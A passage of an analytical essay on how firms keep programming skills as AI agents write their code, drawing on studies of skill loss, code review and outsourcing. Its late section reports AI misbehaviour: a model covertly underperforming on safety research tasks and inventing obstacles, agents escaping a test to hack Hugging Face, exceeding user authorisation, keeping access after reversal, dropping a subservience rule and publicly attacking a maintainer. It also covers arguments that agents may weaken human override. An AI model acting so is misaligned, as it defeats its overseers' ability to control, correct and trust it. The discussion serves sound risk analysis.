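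The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's account of the study gives a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without it. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, as much as 11 minutes in one case. Developers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower with AI, so programming experience didn't prevent this when the tool was new.

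The groups differed most on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. That is close to the skill a person needs to check an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin's plausible explanation is that the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Five participants in Oertel's experiment similarly said that their own mistakes had taught them where to look for faults.

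The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and had no commercial reason to hope for this result. But participants took the quiz right after half an hour's work, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio.

### It depends on how people use it

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

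| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
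| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

One group had the AI write all the code, and a second did the same but then asked questions about the code. The questions took a few more minutes, and the second group scored 86 per cent, more than twice as high as the first. But only two people were in the second group, so its score is little more than an anecdote. A more reliable result is that all three groups who tried to understand the code scored at least 65 per cent, while all three who left the thinking to the AI scored below 40.

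Other studies found similar differences. In Oertel's experiment, people took longer to find faults if they kept more of the AI's lines or pasted in the job description instead of rewording it, and people who did both were slower still. In Balepur's study, students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but even those who approved file by file didn't reach the chatbot group's average.

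Two smaller studies found no clear loss of understanding overall. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) compared how people changed existing programs with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. With Copilot, they worked faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable gain in understanding. Those who understood more had returned to the code more often to inspect and revise it. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss. In a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, summarised by Oertel and colleagues, understanding was about the same with and without AI. But people who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

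Nobody assigned these habits at random, so the findings have the same selection problem as the outsourcing studies. They don't establish that firms need only teach people better habits. Balepur's careful reviewers had also scored higher on the programming test beforehand, so they may have understood more because they were better programmers. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, but with 27 people in the agent group, they call the analysis exploratory.

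People may not change their habits even when they know they understand less. In both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments, people who understood less tended to say so when asked. Yet Balepur's students preferred the agent because it was quick and took little effort. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Does an expert's skill fade?

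None of these experiments shows that anyone lost a skill. To test that, researchers would have to measure experienced programmers' skills, let them delegate for months or years, and then measure again. The Anthropic employee who hadn't written any code for about five months would be a good person to test, ideally alongside a colleague who had kept writing code.

The indirect evidence is weak. Oertel and colleagues cite a survey of 299 science and engineering students by Choudhuri and colleagues, which linked routine, trusting use of AI with less reflection and critical thinking. But students who reflect less may be quicker to trust an AI in the first place. Oertel and colleagues also cite an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who had used ChatGPT were less engaged when they later wrote without it. Only 18 people took part in that later session, and results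 from essay writing may not apply to programming.

Older research on forgetting gives some reason to expect a loss of skill, since people generally get worse at things they stop doing. However, a programmer who reads and corrects an agent's code all day is still practising some of her skills. She may remain able to spot errors but lose the ability to write a program from scratch. That would be tolerable for a firm that only wants her to evaluate and supervise, but not for one that may need to take the work back from the agent.

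### When nobody on the team knows

A firm can manage without every programmer understanding the whole system, as long as someone understands each part and others can find that person. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, therefore treats cognitive debt as a property of a team, the gradual loss of what its members collectively understand about their system. She separates it from technical debt, which is messy code, and from intent debt, her term for a lack of written reasons and goals. An agent could clean up the code while the team's understanding of it declined.

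A team's loss of knowledge can differ from an individual's, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose five engineers maintain a system, and each has a 50 per cent chance of understanding any given part of it. If their knowledge is independent, about 3 per cent of the parts have no engineer who understands them (0.5^5). If using agents cuts each engineer's chance to 20 per cent, that share rises to about 33 per cent (0.8^5). Each engineer's knowledge has fallen by 60 per cent, but the share nobody understands has grown more than tenfold. It could be larger still if all five hand the same tedious jobs to agents, because they would then be ignorant of the same parts.

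Storey gives an example from a course she taught, in which student teams built software products over a semester. By the eighth week one team was stuck. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When she talked with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

This describes the problem well but offers little evidence about its cause. It concerns one team of students, and student teams lost track of how their own programs worked long before AI could write them. Storey accepts that the problem is old. But she thinks the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice, because people used to have to understand at least some of the code to write it.

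Working programmers report similar trouble. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 articles and other sources, most of them by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. One source describes repairs that take four hours instead of ten minutes because nobody understands the system. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and a few overworked people who handle all the work that requires deep knowledge. Newcomers have trouble learning because their colleagues can't explain the code either. One source points out that supervising an AI takes the same programming skills that people may lose by relying on it.

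Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that accepting an agent's code without thinking it through could create a loop. People would understand the system less, so they would be less able to judge the next piece of code and would accept that too. They say nobody has yet established that this loop occurs. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies a similar loop for a client that outsources.

The review shows what programmers worry about, not how common these problems are. By design, it doesn't count how often each one comes up. People who write articles about AI are more likely than most to be enthusiasts or sceptics. Many of the articles also respond to a February 2026 post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, so 76 sources that share a worry amount to far fewer than 76 independent observations.

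None of the studies described here follows a company over several years to see whether its staff can still repair and change their systems as agents take over more of the work. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on how cognitive debt builds up over time, and Balepur and colleagues would like to repeat their quizzes over a series of projects. Nobody in the outsourcing research tested clients' skills before and after outsourcing either. For now, claims that agents are causing whole firms to lose in-house skills rest on experiments that lasted a few hours at most and on the opinions of people who do the work.

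### Managers have always relied on work they couldn't do

Perhaps none of this matters much. A hospital director can't perform surgery, and a restaurant owner may be a bad cook. Storey herself notes that no one person ever had to understand a whole software system, and that programmers have long used libraries they didn't fully understand. If programmers who use agents are becoming managers, they could judge the work as managers do, by its results and by asking for a second opinion.

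This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every programmer must understand every line, but a weaker one to Storey's worry about code that nobody understands. The hospital director depends on competent surgeons, and on other surgeons who would notice if one of them kept making mistakes. When an agent writes code that nobody reads, the firm may have nobody who understands it or would notice its faults. Libraries are different too, because thousands of firms use a popular library and somebody will probably find its faults, whereas only the parcel company uses its routing program.

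Judging by results works best when bad work shows up quickly. Fiat's cars were mostly fine by the time they went on sale, and Balepur's students delivered good web pages that some of them barely understood. In both cases the finished product was little guide to how well its makers would handle the next one.

A manager could also get the second opinion from another agent. The team that translated Bun did this on a large scale, but Sumner, who knew the program, was the one who noticed that the agents had left some functions empty. A firm may need very few people like him, but nobody has measured how many.

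## Which retained-capability practices still work when the supplier is an AI agent?

A firm that wants to keep a few people like Sumner can start from the practices that clients developed for human suppliers. Most still make sense with an AI agent, though nearly all need some adjustment, and a few become much cheaper. Only one clearly fails, which is having people read all the work before they approve it. No study has yet tested whether any of these practices preserves a firm's skills once agents do most of its programming, so the case for each rests on reasoning, clients' experience with contractors and some early evidence about code review.

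### Building some systems by hand

Fiat's engineers designed one car of each type themselves and let suppliers develop later ones from it. Some programmers already divide work with agents this way, for a different reason. One architect in van Heesch and colleagues' focus group writes the first one or two features of a new program by hand, because teaching an agent the right style takes too long when it has no code to imitate. The agent can then build the other features to the same pattern. Programmers who work this way get practice with fairly little extra work, since the firm needs the handwritten code anyway.

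But the practice needs stricter rules with agents than it did at Fiat. A programmer who gets stuck can hand the problem to an agent at once, which a Fiat engineer stuck on a dashboard couldn't do with a supplier. The temptation is greatest on the hard parts, such as debugging, which probably teach the most. A firm that reserves a feature for its own people should have them do those parts without an agent.

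### Choosing what to delegate

Fiat asked how important a component was to customers and how it interacted with the rest of the car. Both questions apply almost unchanged to work given to AI agents. Van Heesch's architects agreed on a similar test, criticality, which combines how uncertain a decision is with how much it would cost to change later. One architect was willing to accept code without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited. Another grew more nervous as the code got closer to a database of 10 million users.

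The architects also thought about interdependence much as Fiat did. One saw no loss of responsibility in not knowing what was inside a component, as long as it was self-contained and the architect could measure its behavior. The parcel company could reasonably let an agent write the program that prints its address labels and not read the code, because a wrong label is easy to spot and affects nothing else. The same isn't true of the rules that match vans to roads. Fiat discovered, though, that a firm can easily overestimate how separate its parts are.

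Fiat's managers could sort components before they signed contracts, whereas an engineer with an agent makes the same choice many times a day, often under a deadline, so a written policy probably won't be enough. The parcel company could set up its system so that nobody can change the van rules without Ana's approval, whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

### Writing detailed specifications

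Specifications matter at least as much with agents, and people can get more practice at writing them. An agent that misunderstands a request produces the wrong program within minutes, whereas Fiat might have waited months for a supplier to deliver the wrong prototype. Several of the architects said working with AI had made them better at specifying, because imprecise requests led directly to wrong results. This is one of the few cases where delegating to agents appears to build a skill the client needs.

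However, it only works for mistakes that show up quickly. When Ana forgot to mention that cold weather shortens a van's range, nothing went wrong until January, and a faster supplier wouldn't have helped her remember.

Roychoudhury and colleagues recommend specifications that a computer can check. Ana could replace a request for routes that suit electric vans with a test that rejects any route longer than the van can drive at minus ten degrees, and run it on every new version. The test would still work after she left. But agents can increasingly write these specifications, and the researchers expect people mostly to judge whether a specification captures what the firm wants. If so, people may also lose practice at writing specifications.

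Written rules can also cause trouble. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. One interviewee complained that agents sometimes treat old decisions as strict rules, though nobody meant them that way. Somebody therefore has to know which rules matter. One architect's organisation keeps a short document of rules for its staff and agents, and only people may edit it.

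### Reading everything before approving it

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by the number of changes that each engineer added to the company's programs. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025. (This figure comes from the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

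Colleagues normally review a change before it goes into the program. The number of changes roughly tripled, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all changes | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
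| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed at least as much as before, even though they commented on a smaller percentage of changes. There were about 3.1 times as many changes, so the number on which a person commented rose by roughly two thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and so got as much practice as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11), so reviewers knew a shrinking share of the company's code.

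The share of changes that the company later undid fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't seem to need more repairs soon afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss many faults and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI.

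Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had proposed to popular software projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Some maintainers may have read these changes without leaving a comment.

Van Heesch and colleagues worry about "fly-by approval", the habit of approving work without reading it carefully. This is their interpretation, not something they measured, and an approval without comment may also follow a careful reading that found no problems. They write that people also lose track of a system when they accept a plausible proposal without learning the reasons for it, or think about a decision too briefly to remember it. Someone who approves forty changes in a morning could easily do all three.

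Newman's survey gives this worry some support. Of the developers who compared their work with the time before AI, 47 per cent said it was now more common for them to review changes less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 per cent said it was less common. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp" changes.

Telling people to be careful isn't enough, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten engineers each spend 10 hours a week on review (the typical developer in Newman's survey spent 6 to 10) and can properly read 300 lines an hour. Together they can read 30,000 lines a week. If agents raise the firm's weekly output to 60,000 lines, the engineers must leave half the code unread, read twice as fast as they properly can, or double their reviewing time to 20 hours each, which is half of a normal working week.

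The firm does better if it combines review with the rule about criticality. Suppose 12,000 of the 60,000 lines are critical. The engineers could read those at half speed, which would take 80 of their 100 hours, and use the other 20 hours to sample 6,000 of the remaining 48,000 lines. They would read less code in total but understand the critical part well. This depends on identifying the critical lines correctly, so the firm still needs people who know the system.

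### Getting more from less review

Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI to review code, 78 per cent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with reviews. They reported slightly more difficulty than others, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to try it. An AI reviewer may well find faults, but it doesn't give anyone at the firm an understanding of the code.

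When the developers picked the remedies other than using AI that had helped most, 27 per cent chose having authors check their own changes before asking for a review. Almost as many chose telling reviewers what a change was for. Blocking very large changes was picked by 11 per cent, although only 18 per cent had used such a limit or seen one in use. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the remedies worked.

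A more radical change would be to examine the people as well as the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, study it and question the people responsible for up to about ninety minutes, without letting them use AI to produce their answers. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of those people would have to understand it. If nobody did, the company would stop releasing anything that depended on the work until somebody had learned it.

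The auditors would need to examine only a sample. If nobody properly understands a quarter of a company's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those projects (1 − 0.75^17). If the share is one in twenty, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits therefore reliably detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous gap, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that looks risky.

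No company is yet known to run such audits, which would resemble Britain's nuclear inspections. A small firm could do something much simpler. In IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*, Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, recommends that developers give an "oral defense" of why they accepted what the AI produced. This seems to be needed, since 49 per cent of respondents to Newman's survey said that authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common, while 26 per cent said they had become rarer.

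### A second supplier and a rehearsed exit

Keeping a second supplier available has become much cheaper, since a new agent doesn't need months to learn the system. To keep that option, the firm has to store its instructions, notes and tests in a form any model can use. Van Heesch's architects considered such portability part of a well-designed set-up.

However, a second agent protects the client against fewer risks than a second contractor would. It helps if the first AI company raises its prices or withdraws its model. A second contractor also employs people who understand this kind of software, and the client could consult or even hire them. A firm with two agents and no programmers still has nobody who can judge the code.

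The rehearsed exit therefore splits into two exercises. In the first, the firm switches to another company's agent for a week and checks that the work continues. This costs little, so it could become routine, unlike a bank's move to a new supplier. In the second, people work without any agent. Ana and her junior colleague Ben could switch theirs off for a day and look for a fault planted in the routing program. If it took them two hours this spring and two days next spring, the company would have evidence, which few firms have, that its staff were losing the ability to do the work themselves.

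One of the architects compared this to aviation, where, according to the architect, the authorities require pilots to fly some of the time without the autopilot. A pilot may have to take over within seconds, while most firms that lost an agent would have days or weeks to respond. But if agents have made a program ten times larger, its programmers can't maintain all of it by hand, however skilled they are. The second exercise should therefore test whether they can keep essential functions running, such as getting today's vans onto the road, and exclude new features.

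### Training juniors

Many firms trained juniors without planning to. A new programmer got the small, dull jobs, and a senior colleague explained what was wrong with the result. Agents now do many of those jobs, and the explanations are disappearing too. In Newman's survey, 62 per cent of respondents agreed that reviewing felt less like mentoring than before, and 19 per cent disagreed. One reviewer said they were no longer building great engineers and had become "just a pass through back to these LLMs".

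Training that depended on this routine is likely to fail unless firms deliberately replace it. Feeny and Willcocks had no good answer to where the next generation of experts would come from after outsourcing, and firms that use agents face the same problem even if they have kept all their programmers. Rohde argues that managers who see plenty of good output may also hire fewer beginners.

Ana could have Ben write a feature himself before he looks at the agent's version, then ask him which is better and why. He would deliver less in his first year. He could also ask the agent to explain its code, a habit associated with higher quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. No one knows yet whether these practices build expertise over several years. Only 8 per cent of the developers in Newman's survey had started reviewing code after AI tools arrived, so researchers have hardly begun to study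 people like Ben.

### What firms have done so far

In 2025 most of the well-known company policies pushed people to use AI more. He et al. mention that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. Some firms have since set limits, but not always to protect skills. Kobie (2026) reports in *Our most prolific engineers* that Amazon told its software engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI. Amazon was reportedly concerned about how quickly its staff's use of AI processing was growing.

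Organizations' policies on human code review contradict each other. According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. Debian, which produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, have guidelines that require a person to review every change.

Rules about working without AI are rarer. A website called No AI Fridays encourages firms to switch off their AI assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation. Firms can leave automated reviewers on, because people can learn from their comments. The site names only one participant, the open-source project htmx, whose self-described CEO says the rule is mandatory there. The site is written partly as a joke and reports no results.

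Larger companies mostly seem to be still discussing what to do. Lubnina's *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников* ("They Fear for the Development of Young Employees") reports that Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect its employees from "cognitive atrophy". It isn't clear that puzzles would help anyone read a routing program. In a June survey of more than 70 senior executives by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), half said that critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only about one firm in ten had a plan to deal with it, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?*. BCG's David Martin suggests that people take a week off from AI every quarter to check that they can still do their jobs as well as before. This is close to a drill, but he gives no example of a firm that has tried it.

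Many programmers already limit their use of AI on their own initiative. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, which IT Brew cites, 59 per cent of developers said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school, and fear of losing skills was one of the main reasons. More than 70 per cent of developers also reported using AI every day that year, so many of those who avoid it must do so only for certain tasks.

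### What is practice worth?

None of these firms has published figures on whether time without AI is worth what it costs. An invented example shows what they would need to know. Suppose ten engineers cost $200,000 each a year and work without AI one day a week, when they get half as much done. The lost work is worth about $200,000 a year (10 × $200,000 × 1/5 × 1/2). Suppose also that their skill would save the firm $4 million if it had to take the work back from its agents, because it wouldn't have to hire and train a new team while its systems stood still. The practice then pays for itself if the chance of having to take the work back is more than 5 per cent a year ($200,000 ÷ $4 million).

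This calculation leaves out the everyday benefits of keeping engineers in practice. If they also catch faults that would have cost $80,000 a year, the net cost falls to $120,000 and the break-even chance to 3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that one day a week is enough to preserve the skill. If it preserves only half of the $4 million saving, the break-even chance rises to 10 per cent, not counting the benefit from catching faults.

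An average also doesn't account for the risk of ruin. A firm that couldn't survive a $4 million loss should be willing to pay more to retain the skill than the average suggests, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. The skill would be worth most if many firms lost access to agents at once, since they would all be trying to hire the same few experienced programmers.

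The chance that a firm will have to go back to writing code by hand is the hardest number to estimate, because no firm is known to have been forced to do so on a large scale. Even Cursor, which nearly lost OpenAI's models, never had to.

### The case for letting coding skills go

That last point supports a serious argument against keeping coding skills at all. If one agent becomes unavailable, the firm will switch to another rather than return to writing code by hand, just as engineers wouldn't go back to doing long calculations on paper. Being able to code might then save the firm $100,000 in an emergency instead of $4 million, so spending $200,000 a year to preserve that ability would lose money even if there were an emergency every year.

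On this view, the firm should spend the money on specifications and tests. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect that the defining skill of future software engineers "will not be writing code". They call manual review an unreliable safeguard because developers already accept AI's code with little scrutiny, which fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied. A good test applies the same checks to every new version and makes agents easier to replace. If agents keep improving, next year's may also be able to repair this year's mistakes.

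Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He also warned that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of the work.

The argument is strong for software whose faults show up quickly and do little harm. It is weaker elsewhere, because it assumes that people can still write good tests after they stop programming. Roychoudhury and colleagues want engineers to decide what to believe when the specification, the tests and the program disagree, which requires being able to read the program. Fiat also planned to keep writing specifications while giving up design, and its specifications got worse. There are two untested reasons why software may turn out differently. People get feedback from agents much faster than Fiat did from its suppliers, and they may still be able to read code after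 they lose the ability to write it.

Keeping a skill that turns out to be unnecessary is also an easier mistake to correct than losing one that turns out to be needed. A firm can stop keeping a few people in practice at any time, having wasted some money, but it may need years to rebuild a lost skill. Fiat found that it had neither the money nor the time to do so. This is a reason to keep some coding skill for now, at least for systems whose failure would be expensive. That reason weakens each year that agents keep improving and firms can still switch freely between them.

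## What changes if the agent itself acts to stay in place?

The case for letting coding skills go assumes that a firm can replace one agent with another. But an agent that writes most of a program makes hundreds of small choices that affect how easily anyone else could take over the work. A misaligned agent, meaning one whose aims differ from those of its users or its developer, could in principle make those choices in ways that make it hard to replace. There seems to be no documented case of this, but a client without in-house capability would find it hard to notice one.

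### What restrains a contractor

A contractor can profit from a client's ignorance too. The parcel company's supplier could double its price partly because nobody else knew the reasons for the program's odd rules, so it had little incentive to write them down. But a contract can require the supplier to document those reasons, a rival can offer to do the work for less, and a court can make the supplier pay for breaching the contract. These checks work because the supplier wants to avoid losing money.

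An agent has no money to lose and signs no contract. The AI company does have a contract with the client, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Treude showing that agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. The developer can still be sued. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to train and supervise its models differently, but it can't deter a model directly. The closest thing to a penalty for an agent is retraining, which usually only the developer can do. Of the checks that clients have on outsourcing vendors, competition applies best to agents, because the client can still try a rival company's model.

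### Three routes to dependence

Suppose the parcel company has had one agent maintain its routing program for two years, and Ana now tries a rival's agent. The rival's agent breaks something with almost every change, while the old one rarely does. The company now depends on the old agent, and this could have happened in three ways.

| Route | What might have happened | Needs a misaligned AI? | What would help |
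|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intended it | Hundreds of hurried changes left duplicate rules all over the program | No | Regular tidying, tests and written reasons |
| The AI company gains from it | The agent keeps its notes in a form that only the company's own products read well | No | Portable notes and competing suppliers |
| The system itself favours it | The agent tends to choose designs that it handles well and others don't | Yes | Retraining, and inspection by people or other models |

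An agent can become hard to replace without trying to, just by working fast with a limited view of the program. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes how agents that each see only part of a system add redundant or mismatched code, which gradually breaks up the structure its designers intended. An agent may also remove an odd-looking piece of code without knowing why it was there. The program can then pass its tests but fail in an unusual case.

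The commercial route is ordinary hold-up, with the AI company as the supplier. The agent could be doing what its developer trained it to do, which would make it aligned with its developer but still bad for the client.

The third route doesn't necessarily require a plan. If developers reward an agent for finishing jobs quickly, and it works fastest on code in its own peculiar style, training could strengthen that style even though nobody asked for it. A more worrying version involves an agent that considers that people might overrule or replace it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override works against an agent's goal, whatever that goal is. By this argument, weakening people's ability to step in could be rational even for a single agent told to serve human welfare. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any existing agent reasons this way.

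In all three cases, Ana would see a program that only one agent can change safely. To tell the cases apart, she would have to know whether a simpler design had been available and whether the agent had any good reason to avoid it. A client loses that kind of judgement when it stops doing the work. She couldn't rely on the agent's own explanation either.

Even developers struggle to identify why a model underperforms. OpenAI's researchers noticed that, when working on AI safety research, their model GPT-6 Astra added needless steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It met about 10 per cent of the hidden requirements on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the others. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI researcher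 who had no evidence that this apparent sabotage was strategic. He thought the model might find such tasks suspicious and be reluctant to refuse them openly.

A client such as Ana could use the same method by requesting the same change twice and saying in only one request that a rival's agent will maintain the program from now on. Accidental clutter shouldn't depend on who maintains the program next, so if the version written after that notice were consistently harder to take over, she would have reason to suspect one of the other two routes. Somebody would still have to judge which version was harder to take over, and she couldn't tell from the comparison whether the AI company had trained the agent to behave this way or the tendency had arisen by accident.

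### When institutions stop needing people

The best-known argument that people could lose control without any AI plotting against them is about whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people something they want. This is partly because people deliberately keep it that way, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them cooperative, whatever its leaders would prefer. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

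If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. The systems then drift away from what people want, and people become less able to correct them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this doesn't require "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". Each AI could follow its instructions while the systems together move in a direction nobody chose.

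Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills once they expect AI to take over the work, which may be well before it can. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes a further reason to use AI. A firm does this on a small scale when it stops training junior programmers because it expects next year's agent to be better. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this reasoning to governments, arguing that delegation wears down people's abilities until they can no longer contest the decisions, which makes the loss permanent.

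*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about the future, and critics have disputed several of its steps. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which describes itself as rough notes, objects that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of companies, land and machines, who would still be people. Most people might lose their influence, but a few would gain enormously, so the danger would be a concentration of power among people. Those few could also ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading and agree to change course. The notes accept that everyone could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guess that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be a good idea, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

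Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. If the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* calls answering a problem in one system by pointing to another a shell game, because the loss of reliance on people affects all the systems at once.

The history of outsourcing partly supports both sides. Owning something is different from being able to direct it. Fiat's shareholders still owned the company when its purchasing managers didn't know what to ask suppliers for, so the point about capital is more about who gets the money than about who understands the work. Fiat's managers also discovered that losing capability slowly doesn't guarantee a timely response.

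But Fiat, General Motors and the US Coast Guard all took back some control. This fits Jedlička's objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, so the course of events may branch or reverse. Some American banks have already reacted this way. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. No bank had suffered such an incident itself, but several then limited what their own agents can reach and how long they can work, and at least some made plans to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down (Business Standard, *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, 2026).

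### Agents that exceed their instructions

Plenty of evidence shows that agents do things nobody authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested agents in 6,864 runs, and in 19.2 per cent of them the agent went beyond what the user had allowed. The rate ranged from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent between models, but barely changed with how long a model reasoned. These were test tasks, so the rate in everyday work may be quite different. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of what went wrong. In 7.5 per cent of the reports, the agent had expanded the task without permission, and in 4.2 per cent it had taken a serious or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 1.2 per cent, the agent had asked too often.

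The most serious incident became public in July 2026. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of a confined cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI called this "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations", while the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited it as a significant loss of control. Both descriptions can be true, because agents can escape their operators' control while pursuing only a good test result.

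In October, India's computer emergency agency reported that AI developers' models had reached live systems at Indian organisations while working on other tasks. None of the organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. They learned of it only because the developers found the activity in their own reviews and disclosed it.

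A few incidents come closer to an agent holding on to its position. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* ("OpenAI Reports Four Incidents with AI Agents") describes an agent that was only supposed to look up public information. It changed an organisation's internal system and kept its access even after the changes were reversed. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that one agent removed its "obligation to be subservient". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a volunteer maintainer of a software project who rejected an agent's contribution because AI had written it. The agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. However, that agent was trying to get its work into a program, and none of these agents is known to have made a client's software harder to hand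 to somebody else.

There seems to be no published case of an AI agent making a codebase dependent on that agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have looked and those most likely to be affected are the least able to notice.

Records of who repairs agents' code show no such case either, although the large share of fixes made by the same agent might suggest one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 263 confirmed fixes to agents' work in popular open-source projects, all made within 30 days. The same agent wrote 69.6 per cent of them, people wrote 27.4 per cent, and a different agent wrote 3 per cent. The simplest explanation is habit, because a team that used one agent in May will probably use it again in June. Similarly, people made 89 per cent of the fixes to work that came from a person.

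People seem to do most of the maintenance over longer periods and for all kinds of changes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made 83 per cent of later changes to files that AI had created. The study identified agents by their account names, so it would have counted a change as human if a person had an agent write it and then submitted it under her own name.

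If agents were making their code hard for others to change, people might leave it unchanged for longer. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code written by people and agents in 215 projects. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, stayed unchanged for longer than code by people, but that could also be because the code was good. For Devin, the most independent agent they studied, they found no difference within the same project. Across projects, the result for Devin depended heavily on the statistical method, so this kind of evidence probably can't show whether agents make their code hard to change.

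### Could an agent keep it up?

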